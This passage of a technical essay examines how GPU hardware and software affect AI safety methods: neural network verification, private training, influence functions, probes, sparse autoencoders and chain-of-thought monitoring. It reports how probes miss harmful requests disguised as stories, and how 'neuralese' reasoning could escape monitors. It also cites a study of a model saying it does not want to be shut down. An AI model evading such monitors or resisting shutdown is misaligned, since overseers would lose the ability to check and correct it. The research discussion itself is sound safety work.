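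GPUs seem to matter more for large networks. On VGGNet16, nnenum ran out of time on every problem. The three verifiers that ran on machines without a GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth overall, and Ladner and colleagues say the best performers use GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound. However, the verifiers differ in much more than their hardware, and NNV, which finished fifth, uses the GPU for only one of its methods.

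Splitting problems into cases accounts for much of the winner's lead. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looked for counterexamples and then applied CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison exaggerates the weakness of bounds alone, because SuperSimple had no GPU and the designers of several problem sets had removed problems that plain CROWN could solve. Still, it suggests that verifiers need many cases as well as bounds that are quick to compute, and GPUs are good at processing many cases together.

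Parts of the older approach survived the field's move to GPUs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, combines bounds computed on a GPU with a technique that Reluplex also used. When a branch ends in a contradiction, the program identifies which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, so rebuilding a verifier for GPUs may no longer take years of specialist work.

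The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. Some VGGNet16 problems let only one pixel change, which fixes most ReLUs as active or inactive, although others let all 150,528 input values change. The vision transformers had about 1/2,000 as many weights, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 61.5% of their problems. That benchmark excluded images that plain CROWN could verify, so the rate would be higher on an unfiltered set of images.

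Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. That result is hard to trust because the problems' designers had also left out images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably not have been penalized. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

Another set of problems came from networks trained to be provably robust. The most accurate of them labelled 85.37% of unaltered test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60.28% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 14.33%. The best network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255 labelled fewer than 58% of unaltered images correctly. Training a network to resist larger changes evidently greatly reduces its accuracy, which a verifier cannot restore.

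### Proofs about numbers that the chip rounds

The proof that y ≤ 2 concerns real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ comes to 0, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 comes to 1. The order of additions affects the answer, and a GPU library may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Rounding can make the verifier compute a limit that is slightly too low, and it can make the network produce a value that the exact formula rules out.

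In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They argue that a practical verifier must account for every rounding error, or at least allow for the worst case, in both its own arithmetic and the network's.

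Rounding error can also make proofs unsound on CPUs. Reluplex ran on a CPU and used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, because arithmetic with exact fractions is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its table if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said this didn't guarantee soundness.

Some later tools do better, though not yet at full speed on a GPU. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in 2026, claim soundness under rounding only when it runs on a CPU. One way to get this soundness is to round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that rounding errors can only loosen the bounds. Standard GPU kernels for matrix products don't offer this kind of rounding, so a GPU tool would need new kernels or a safety margin large enough to cover all the rounding errors.

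The competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed program on a CPU. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points but couldn't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on numerical details.

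Another set of problems contains counterexamples that Zhang's group hid where standard attacks rarely find them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and got one problem wrong, its only wrong answer in the main track, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong. These errors may come from ordinary bugs rather than rounding, but that makes little difference to anyone relying on a proof.

It may be better to separate finding a proof from checking it. Any α between 0 and 1 and any β of at least zero give a valid bound, however the program found them. A GPU could therefore do the long search in fast arithmetic, without controlling rounding errors, and save the final splits and multipliers. A slower program could then recompute each bound once with careful rounding. Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for the competition. The check could still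 be slow with millions of final cases, but it would need no search and would be easy to divide among many CPUs.

### How far this is from language models

A faster chip does little to offset the growth in the number of cases. If bounds rule out nothing early, each additional uncertain ReLU doubles the work, so a chip a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more in the same time. ACAS Xu has 300 ReLUs. A transformer with vectors of 4,096 numbers typically has about 16,000 neurons in each feed-forward block, and each neuron takes a separate value for every token. With 32 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, that makes about half a billion values. Verification at that scale would need bounds tight enough to make nearly all splits unnecessary.

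Attention makes tight bounds hard to get. A ReLU acts on a single number, but attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If the query and the key both equal some x between −1 and 1, their product x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives it a lower bound of −1. Softmax then makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose attention is split between two tokens, and the difference between their scores is known only to lie between −5 and 5. The first token's weight could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.3%, so the bound passed to the next layer contains almost no information.

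Results on real language models are still narrow. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would predict the same next token if the numbers that represent the text shifted slightly. For shifts within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. These certificates aren't strict proofs, because the method multiplies an estimate of the error by a safety factor of 2, chosen because a smaller factor had let some false certificates through. A shift that small is also unlikely to turn one word into another, so the result covers numerical noise but not rephrased questions.

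A proof that covers real changes of wording has to cover many separate texts, rather than a smooth region around one text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every text in the set. The alternative is to describe the set compactly, for instance as all texts that match a pattern, and reason about the pattern.

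Developers could also try to build language models that are easier to verify, for example by limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against a single limit on the whole model, because the estimates get more pessimistic with every layer and the limit would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token. In the sparse network of Gao and colleagues, the head that closes strings relies on such sharp attention to copy the type of quotation mark.

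Rounding would also be a bigger problem for language models, which usually run in 16-bit numbers or smaller. Depending on the format, 16-bit numbers are about 8,000 to 65,000 times coarser than 32-bit numbers, so a proof with a comfortable margin in 32-bit arithmetic could lose all of it in 16-bit arithmetic.

All these obstacles depend at least partly on computation or better algorithms, but writing down the property to prove does not. Even for aircraft, this was harder than it looked. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the formula. On another property, Reluplex found a real discrepancy with the original lookup table, and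 the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

The competition's closest approach to chatbot safety has the same difficulty. It includes two classifiers of about 4,000 weights each, one that detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical questions. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, converted them all to lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them. The verifier has to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. With a limit of 20 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080. It found that the classifier was right everywhere in 418 boxes and wrong somewhere in the other 662.

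These answers are rigorous, but they concern boxes of numbers rather than sentences. A point inside a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a failure doesn't always mean that some wording fools the classifier. A paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the much larger language model that converts sentences to numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

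Properties such as "never deceives the user" or "never helps anyone build a weapon" are even harder to write as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs. Research programmes for AI with guarantees need such formulas, or useful substitutes, before any verifier can run. A different chip or a better kernel wouldn't provide them, so poor fit to the hardware can't be the main reason nobody has proved such properties of a language model.

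## What information do standard training and serving programs discard?

Verification needed new algorithms before it could use GPUs well. Several other safety methods already consist mostly of matrix products and work on ordinary transformers, but they need numbers that standard programs discard. Moving numbers to and from a GPU's main memory is slow, and the memory is small, so a fast program keeps only what its next step needs. A training program keeps the total change to each weight, and a program serving users keeps mostly what the model needs to produce the next token. A safety researcher may instead want to know how much one document contributed to that total change, or what a middle layer computed.

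### Gradients that the program adds together

The training program computes a layer's gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, as the matrix product XᵀG. Each entry is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. The tensor cores add these terms as they multiply, so the program never computes a single training example's contribution separately.

Keeping those contributions apart takes a lot of memory. For a model with a billion weights, the summed gradient takes 4 GB at 4 bytes per number. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 256 takes about 1 TB. The memory grows with the batch size times the number of weights (*Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, 2026).

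The program could process one example at a time and keep only one gradient in memory. But the chip would then have to fetch all the weights again for every example, which would leave much of its computing capacity unused if the examples are short.

This problem has held back differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Without such a limit, a language model can memorise and repeat private details from its training text. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one example. For any set S of possible trained models,

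P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. With ε = 2 and a tiny δ, one example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, changes each training step as follows:

1. It computes the gradient for each example separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, it shrinks the gradient to length C. This is called clipping.
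3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise in proportion to C, and then updates the weights.

The program has to clip each example's gradient before adding the gradients together. If one example has a gradient of length 100 and the others have gradients of length 1, shrinking the sum would leave that example just as dominant as before.

### A software problem on the same chip

*Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2020) suggests that frameworks had become "too optimized" for ordinary training. Nearly everyone needed only the average gradient, so frameworks generally gave no access to the gradient for each training example. In 2018 one of PyTorch's creators said such access was "currently impossible" with the techniques they used, and another said it would mean changing more than 5,000 lines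 of code. Differentially private training needs each example's gradient, so it was slow. One group reported that its implementation ran 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training, and another group's training time rose from 12 minutes to 14 hours.

Subramani and colleagues found that most of this slowdown was avoidable. Google's framework JAX has a function that turns code for one example into code for a whole batch, and a compiler that fuses the resulting operations. They used both features, and added similar ones to a TensorFlow library for private training. They then timed six small models on one NVIDIA GPU. Four of the results, in seconds per pass through the training data, were:

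| Model | Ordinary training, fastest framework | Private training, JAX or improved TensorFlow | Private training, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.42 | 0.53 | 6.50 |
| Photograph classifier | 1.7 | 7.3 | 12 |
| Word-embedding network | 0.11 | 0.23 | 3.8 |
| LSTM | 3.6 | 8.2 | 407 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. NVIDIA supplies a fast fused kernel for it, which PyTorch and TensorFlow use in ordinary training but could not use in private training. JAX was not affected because it builds its LSTM from simple operations instead of using a special kernel. A kernel written for the common case can therefore make less common uses look slower than they need to be.

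This is close to a pure software lottery, because the LSTM's training time fell about 50-fold with the same chip and training algorithm. But the largest model had only 1.1 million weights, so 256 per-example gradients would take about 1 GB. A model with a billion weights would need about a terabyte, and better compilation doesn't remove that requirement.

### Measuring a gradient without storing it

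An algorithm for avoiding that terabyte already existed. DP-SGD needs the length of each example's gradient, but it needs the gradients themselves only as a sum. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) showed how to get the lengths with little extra computation. Goodfellow wanted to choose useful training examples more often, not to protect privacy.

Suppose one token passes through one linear layer. Let h be the token's input activations and g the rates of change of the loss for the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is a table whose entry in row k and column l is hₖgₗ. Its squared length is the sum of all the squared entries, which splits into two factors:

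Σₖ Σₗ hₖ²gₗ² = (Σₖ hₖ²)(Σₗ gₗ²).

The gradient's length is therefore the length of h times the length of g. If h = (3, 4) and g = (1, 2, 2), their lengths are 5 and 3, so the gradient's length is 15. Its six entries are 3, 6, 6, 4, 8 and 8, and their squares add up to 225, which is 15 squared. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the program can compute the length from the 8,192 numbers in h and g instead of the 16.8 million gradient entries.

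The squared lengths for all the layers add up to the squared length of each example's whole gradient. The program then multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs the backward pass again. The standard product XᵀG now adds up clipped gradients, so the tensor cores can compute it as usual.

A training example for a language model has many tokens, and its gradient is the sum of one table per token. Lengths of sums don't simply add, so the program also has to account for how the tables overlap. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended Goodfellow's formula to this case:

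squared length = Σₛ Σₜ (hₛ · hₜ)(gₛ · gₜ),

where s and t each run over all the tokens. They named the method ghost clipping, since the per-example gradient never appears. It used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a PyTorch library that stores the gradients. On a GPU with 24 GB of memory, it could train the large version of GPT-2, for which Opacus and JAX could not fit even one example. The extra backward pass adds about two-thirds to the arithmetic, by EleutherAI's rule of thumb.

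The formula's memory use grows with the square of the text's length, because it needs two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. According to *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), the formula saves memory only if 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer, where T is the number of tokens. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, it saves memory for texts of up to about 2,900 tokens. The paper therefore recommends combining the two methods. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that computing the full gradient also moves less data once texts are long enough.

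Ghost clipping also assumes that each layer has its own weights. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that the method relies on separate contributions from each layer. Many language models, however, use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into predictions. That matrix's gradient is the sum of two parts, and adding their squared lengths ignores how much they reinforce or cancel each other. Changing the architecture may therefore require changing the privacy code too.

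### What private training still costs

*VaultGemma* (2025), a report from Google, describes a language model with a billion weights, trained privately from the start. Its developers call it the largest open model of this kind. They used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and a vectorised form of per-example clipping, which had also worked for Subramani and colleagues. Each core processed four examples at once, and the program added up the results of 64 rounds before updating the weights. The average batch had about 518,000 examples, each 1,024 tokens long. Storing a separate gradient for every example in the batch at once would have taken about 2 petabytes.

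The batches were large because the noise has less effect when it is spread over more examples. Over 100,000 updates, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of its dataset. At 6 operations per weight per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A model with ten times as many weights, trained in the ordinary way on a trillion tokens, would take a fifth of that. Better software can greatly reduce the computation that clipping takes, but large batches are needed because of the noise, which the privacy guarantee requires on any chip.

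Even with all this computation, VaultGemma is much weaker than recent models of its size. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, compared with 39.8% for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, it scored 39.1%, below Gemma 3 (61.0%) and GPT-2 (47.9%). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of the models' writing was factually supported. On questions about AI, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. Privacy probably doesn't explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

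The developers also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, whereas every other Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

The formal guarantee, with ε at most 2, covers single 1,024-token sequences and treats repeated sequences as separate examples. If a private detail appears in seven sequences, the combined limit rises to about e¹⁴, or 1.2 million, which guarantees almost nothing. To protect a person rather than a passage, a developer would need to group that person's data, which is hard with text from the web.

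### Which training examples caused a behaviour?

Influence functions also need the gradients of individual examples, but use them to explain a model after training. They estimate how the model's behaviour would change if the training set had contained one more copy of a given text. For example, if an assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down, these estimates could help show whether it is repeating a particular passage or drawing on a broader pattern.

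Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used the formula

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and f for the behaviour, measured as the log probability of a given answer. L(z, θ) is the loss on a training text z, and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. H is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves upward as the weights move in each direction. An example has little influence if the weight change that would reduce its loss would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

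Suppose a model has a single weight, f rises by 2 per unit of that weight, the loss on z falls by 3 per unit, and H is 6. The influence is −2 × (−3) / 6 = 1, so adding one copy of z to a training set of N texts would raise f by about 1/N.

For a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries and would occupy about 4 million terabytes. Earlier researchers avoided storing it with an iterative method that often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it starts from two much smaller tables, one for how the layer's input activations vary together and one for how its output gradients do. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each table has 16.8 million entries, whereas the layer's part of H would have about 280 trillion. The program can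 then apply the approximate H⁻¹ with a few dense matrix products, which suit a GPU well. A further correction stores one more number per weight.

This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with 300 million in earlier work. But even after approximating H, they still needed the gradient of every training text they wanted to compare. Computing all of these takes as much work as the original training, and a simple program would repeat that work for every behaviour. For a model with 10 billion weights, that could mean another ten months on a B200. Saving the gradients during training wouldn't help, since each text's gradient would take up 40 GB, and Grosse and colleagues found that loading gradients from disk was slower than computing them again.

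They tried two ways to reduce this computation. The simpler one computes gradients only for the 10,000 texts that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer, so it misses texts that are related in meaning but not in wording. The other handles many questions in a single pass through the data, which is possible because a training text's gradient doesn't depend on the question. To fit the question gradients in memory, they compressed each matrix to rank 32, which means storing 64 times fewer numbers for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer. The program could then hold hundreds of questions at once with almost no effect on the estimates. If a hundred questions share the ten-month pass, it takes about three days per question.

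The texts that most influenced the answer of a model with 810 million weights to the question about being shut down only shared short strings of words with that answer. The most influential texts for the largest model included a science-fiction scene with a computer named Hal and a story about a man near death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues take such results as evidence that role-playing behaviour comes mainly from imitation, not sophisticated planning.

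More computing power would not fix all of the method's weaknesses. Influence functions for neural networks poorly predict what retraining would do, so Grosse and colleagues interpret them as describing a model that stays close to its final weights. They expect the estimates to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They also searched only a fraction of the training text, looked at only the feed-forward weights, and studied models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. A chip that supplied per-example gradients with no extra computation would make the search complete, but it would not make the formula more accurate.

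### Numbers that never reach memory

A serving program discards even more. It keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens because attention uses them to process later ones. It overwrites most other activations as soon as the next operation has used them, and some never reach the chip's main memory.

FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the clearest example. Attention gives every pair of tokens a weight, so a text of 100,000 tokens has up to 10 billion weights per head, or 20 GB in 16-bit numbers. Writing this table of weights to memory and reading it back would take far longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention instead computes a small block of scores in the chip's fast local memory, uses it to update each token's weighted average of values, and discards it. Because softmax depends on the total over a whole row, the kernel keeps a running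 total and rescales its partial result as new blocks arrive. This gives the same output as computing the full table, apart from rounding, without ever storing the table.

Someone who wants to know which tokens a head attended to must therefore recompute the weights or switch to a slower kernel. Recomputing the weights for one token in that text can take little compute, because there are only 100,000 per head and a program can calculate them from that token's query and the stored keys. Recomputing every weight in every layer for many texts takes a lot of compute.

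Other fused kernels cause the same problem. Interpretability tools usually attach a small function, called a hook, that the framework runs whenever one part of the network finishes. If a compiler has merged several parts into one kernel, the hook can't read the values computed between them. Changing an activation to see its effect also requires interrupting the program before the next layer. Researchers have to undo some of the fusion, or developers have to build in places to stop. *Gemma Scope*, a set of interpretability tools from Google DeepMind, used an in-house program called Mishax to expose the activations inside Google's Gemma 2 models. Researchers outside companies can use open libraries such as NNsight, which gives access to the internals of PyTorch models and also works with vLLM, a popular serving program.

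The activation vector that passes from one layer to the next is easy to get on almost any system, because the program has to produce it as input for the next layer. In a model with 70 billion weights, this vector typically has 8,192 numbers, so copying it takes about 16 kilobytes per token.

### Linear probes

A linear probe uses exactly that vector. It is a list of weights w, one for each number in the vector, that someone has trained on labelled examples to detect one thing, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. If xⱼ is the vector for token j and the text has n tokens, the probe's score is

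(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ,

and the system flags the text if the score is above a threshold. In a model with 70 billion weights, this takes 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model itself does about 70 billion. The probe adds about one part in 8.5 million to the arithmetic. Asking a second, equally capable language model to check each text could double the cost.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, and compared the probes with language models prompted to spot harmful requests. Its overall error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

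| Classifier | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
| Rolling-window probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.53% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in long prompts. It averaged over up to about a million tokens, most of them harmless code, so the few tokens that mattered had little effect on the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but after training on short prompts it failed in much the same way. The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the score.

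In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have lower overall error than every probe, although the paper claims in places that the probes outperform the language models. It also warns that many of the differences are within wide margins of error. There is better support for the finding that the best probes came close to the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe decided the clear cases and passed fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, the combination had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The work contributed to probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

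Training the probes was harder than running them, again because of memory. At 16 kilobytes per token, the activations from one layer for a million-token prompt would take 16 GB. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the program had to keep moving activations in and out of the chips' memory. The rolling-window probe avoided most of this extra cost by training only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk when a probe reads a single layer. Anthropic researchers whose probes read many layers recommend recomputing the activations instead, because the storage needed grows with the number of layers.

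Disguised attacks remained a serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as stories, and the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them. Flash missed 21%, so the difficulty isn't unique to probes. Reading activations takes so little compute that developers can check every prompt, but attackers can still fool the check.

### The price of sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for something that somebody has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder tries to find a model's features without being told what they are. It is meant to undo superposition. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which an encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers,

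c = ReLU(Mx + b).

Here M is a matrix and b a list of offsets, both learned in training. A second matrix, the decoder, then maps c to an approximation of x. Training rewards accurate approximations and penalises the use of many nonzero entries in c. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one recognisable concept. Weight-sparse training has a similar aim but, unlike a sparse autoencoder, changes the model itself.

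The encoder suits a GPU because it is a large dense matrix product, but it requires a lot of arithmetic. For most purposes, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends autoencoders with about 262,000 entries, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the encoder and decoder together have about 2.1 billion weights, and they cover only one point in the network. The encoder alone does about a billion multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe at the same point.

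The activations take up even more room than the weights. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes in 16-bit format, while the token it represents is a few letters of text. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. Training the autoencoders took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The autoencoders have hundreds of billions of weights in total, far more than the models they were meant to explain.

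Few universities could afford to train a full set of autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) says this cost had limited research outside industry, and gives that as the reason for releasing a set. It covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and some layers of the 27-billion one. Anyone can now download an autoencoder instead of training it, as they can with the model itself.

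But an autoencoder describes the activations of the model it was trained on, so each new generation of models needs new autoencoders. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained a set for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*, covering all the layers of five models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. They added transcoders, which predict the output of part of the network instead of rebuilding its input, and tools that follow features across several layers. Google DeepMind (2025) suggests using the set to study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and cases where a model's stated reasoning doesn't match its internal state.

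It is less clear that the features are worth this much. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature and score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) challenges these scores. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features score as well as a trained model's, a high score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. The features may still be real, but researchers need other evidence, such as changing a feature and checking that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) raises another problem, because if the set of features depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights, no single autoencoder can provide a complete list of the model's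 concepts.

Google's choices also suggest some limits to sparse autoencoders. Four of the researchers who built the first Gemma Scope later worked on the Gemini probes, and none of the probes in their main comparison used a sparse autoencoder. They had labelled examples of cyberattacks, so they could train a detector directly. The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody has such examples because nobody yet knows what to look for.

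## Is readable chain of thought a by-product of parallel training?

Searching for a model's unstated considerations with sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but some models write out their reasoning. These reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. A second program, a monitor, can check that text for signs of planned misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can catch far more than monitoring only actions and answers. Some researchers think models reason in readable text partly because GPUs made the alternatives inefficient to train, which would make this safety benefit an accidental by-product of the hardware and software stack.

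### Training on every position at once

When a transformer with 32 layers trains on a text of 4,096 tokens, it needs tokens 1 to 2,000 to predict token 2,001. Those tokens are already in the text, so the program doesn't have to wait for the model's own prediction of token 2,000. It can run the first layer on all 4,096 positions together, then the second layer, and so on, while a mask stops each position from using later tokens. The forward pass takes 32 sequential steps, one per layer, however long the text is.

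Now suppose the model also feeds the top layer's hidden state for each token into the bottom layer for the next. The model can't start on a token until the previous one has gone through all 32 layers. The forward pass now takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 sequential steps, and the backward pass has to go through them in reverse.

Both models do about the same amount of arithmetic. But the transformer multiplies each weight matrix by 4,096 vectors at a time, while the recurrent model multiplies it by only one, so the chip has to fetch all the recurrent model's weights again for every token. On a B200 at peak speed, the transformer's forward pass takes about 23 milliseconds, not counting the attention scores. The recurrent model's takes at least 6.6 seconds, about 280 times as long.

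A developer can recover most of this loss by processing about 300 texts side by side, so that each weight is used in 300 multiplications every time it is fetched. But every copy of the model then needs 1.2 million tokens per update, and a run with 1,000 copies needs 1.2 billion. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post collecting the main arguments on both sides, points out that adding more text to each update brings sharply diminishing returns beyond a critical batch size.

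Some recurrent models avoid the penalty. Mamba-2 also carries a state from token to token, but its updates are linear in that state, so a program can rewrite them as matrix products. A state that passes through a full stack of layers changes nonlinearly, and no general way is known to rewrite its updates like this.

### The argument from GPUs to readable reasoning

The transformer's parallel training limits how long it can reason without writing anything. In layer 5, a token can use what layer 4 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 20 computed for them. Results only move to higher layers, so in a 32-layer model they can pass through at most 32 layers. To send a result back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token, which then becomes part of the input.

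Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for monitoring on this limit in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They argue that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer must pass through the chain of thought, which people can understand by default. They call this the externalized reasoning property. It covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but this is only a tendency, which is a weaker basis for a safety check.

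*AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, links readable chain of thought to hardware. It describes a model that skips the text and feeds its internal vectors back to its own early layers, a method it calls neuralese. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one 16-bit number, whereas the internal vector has thousands of numbers. Neuralese could therefore pass on over 1,000 times as much information per step, in a form that people can't easily read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors believed that no leading company had yet built this into its best models, and guessed that the gain was too small to make up for the lost parallelism and the poor use of GPUs.

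The argument is that GPUs favor parallel training, parallel training rules out a nonlinear hidden state between tokens, and without that state long reasoning has to go through text. The arithmetic supports the first two steps. It is still a guess that companies avoided such a state because they would lose parallel training. Korbak and colleagues don't rely on that guess, since they argue only from the transformer's structure.

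The figure of 1,000 also overstates how tight the text bottleneck is. Later tokens can still attend to the keys and values of earlier ones, so a transformer already passes along a great deal of hidden information. But it can't process that information for more steps than it has layers.

### Human text and reinforcement learning

Even if chips had run recurrent models efficiently, developers might not have built models that reason in vectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the internet contains many examples of people reasoning in words, but no comparable collection of good hidden states for a model to imitate. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, therefore teaches it to reason in words on any hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives this as the reason developers don't just loop a model until it has solved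 the problem.

Human writing also explains why the text makes sense, which the bottleneck can't. The bottleneck only forces a model to write tokens, and a model that had learned entirely by trial and error could give those tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and rely on the habits models pick up from human language to rule it out in practice.

Long chains of recurrence also make a recurrent network's gradients unstable, as researchers have known for about 30 years. Faster sequential hardware would have let people try more remedies, but it wouldn't have removed the instability.

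The hardware penalty is also much smaller in reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model writes out attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. The text doesn't exist in advance, so a transformer also has to produce it one token at a time. On a B200, both designs take at least 6.6 seconds to generate a single attempt of 4,096 tokens. The transformer can then compute its gradients in one parallel pass over the finished text, which takes about 0.07 seconds. The recurrent model has to work back through the tokens one at a time, which takes at least another 6.6 seconds. In total it takes about twice as long as the transformer, whereas a full pre-training step on one text would take it nearly 190 times as long.

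*AI 2027* now reflects this. The original wording, which *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes at length, attributed the inefficiency to training in general. The current version attributes it only to pre-training and to later training on fixed example answers. It forecasts that neuralese will look much more worthwhile by April 2027, partly because the later phases will make up more of total training.

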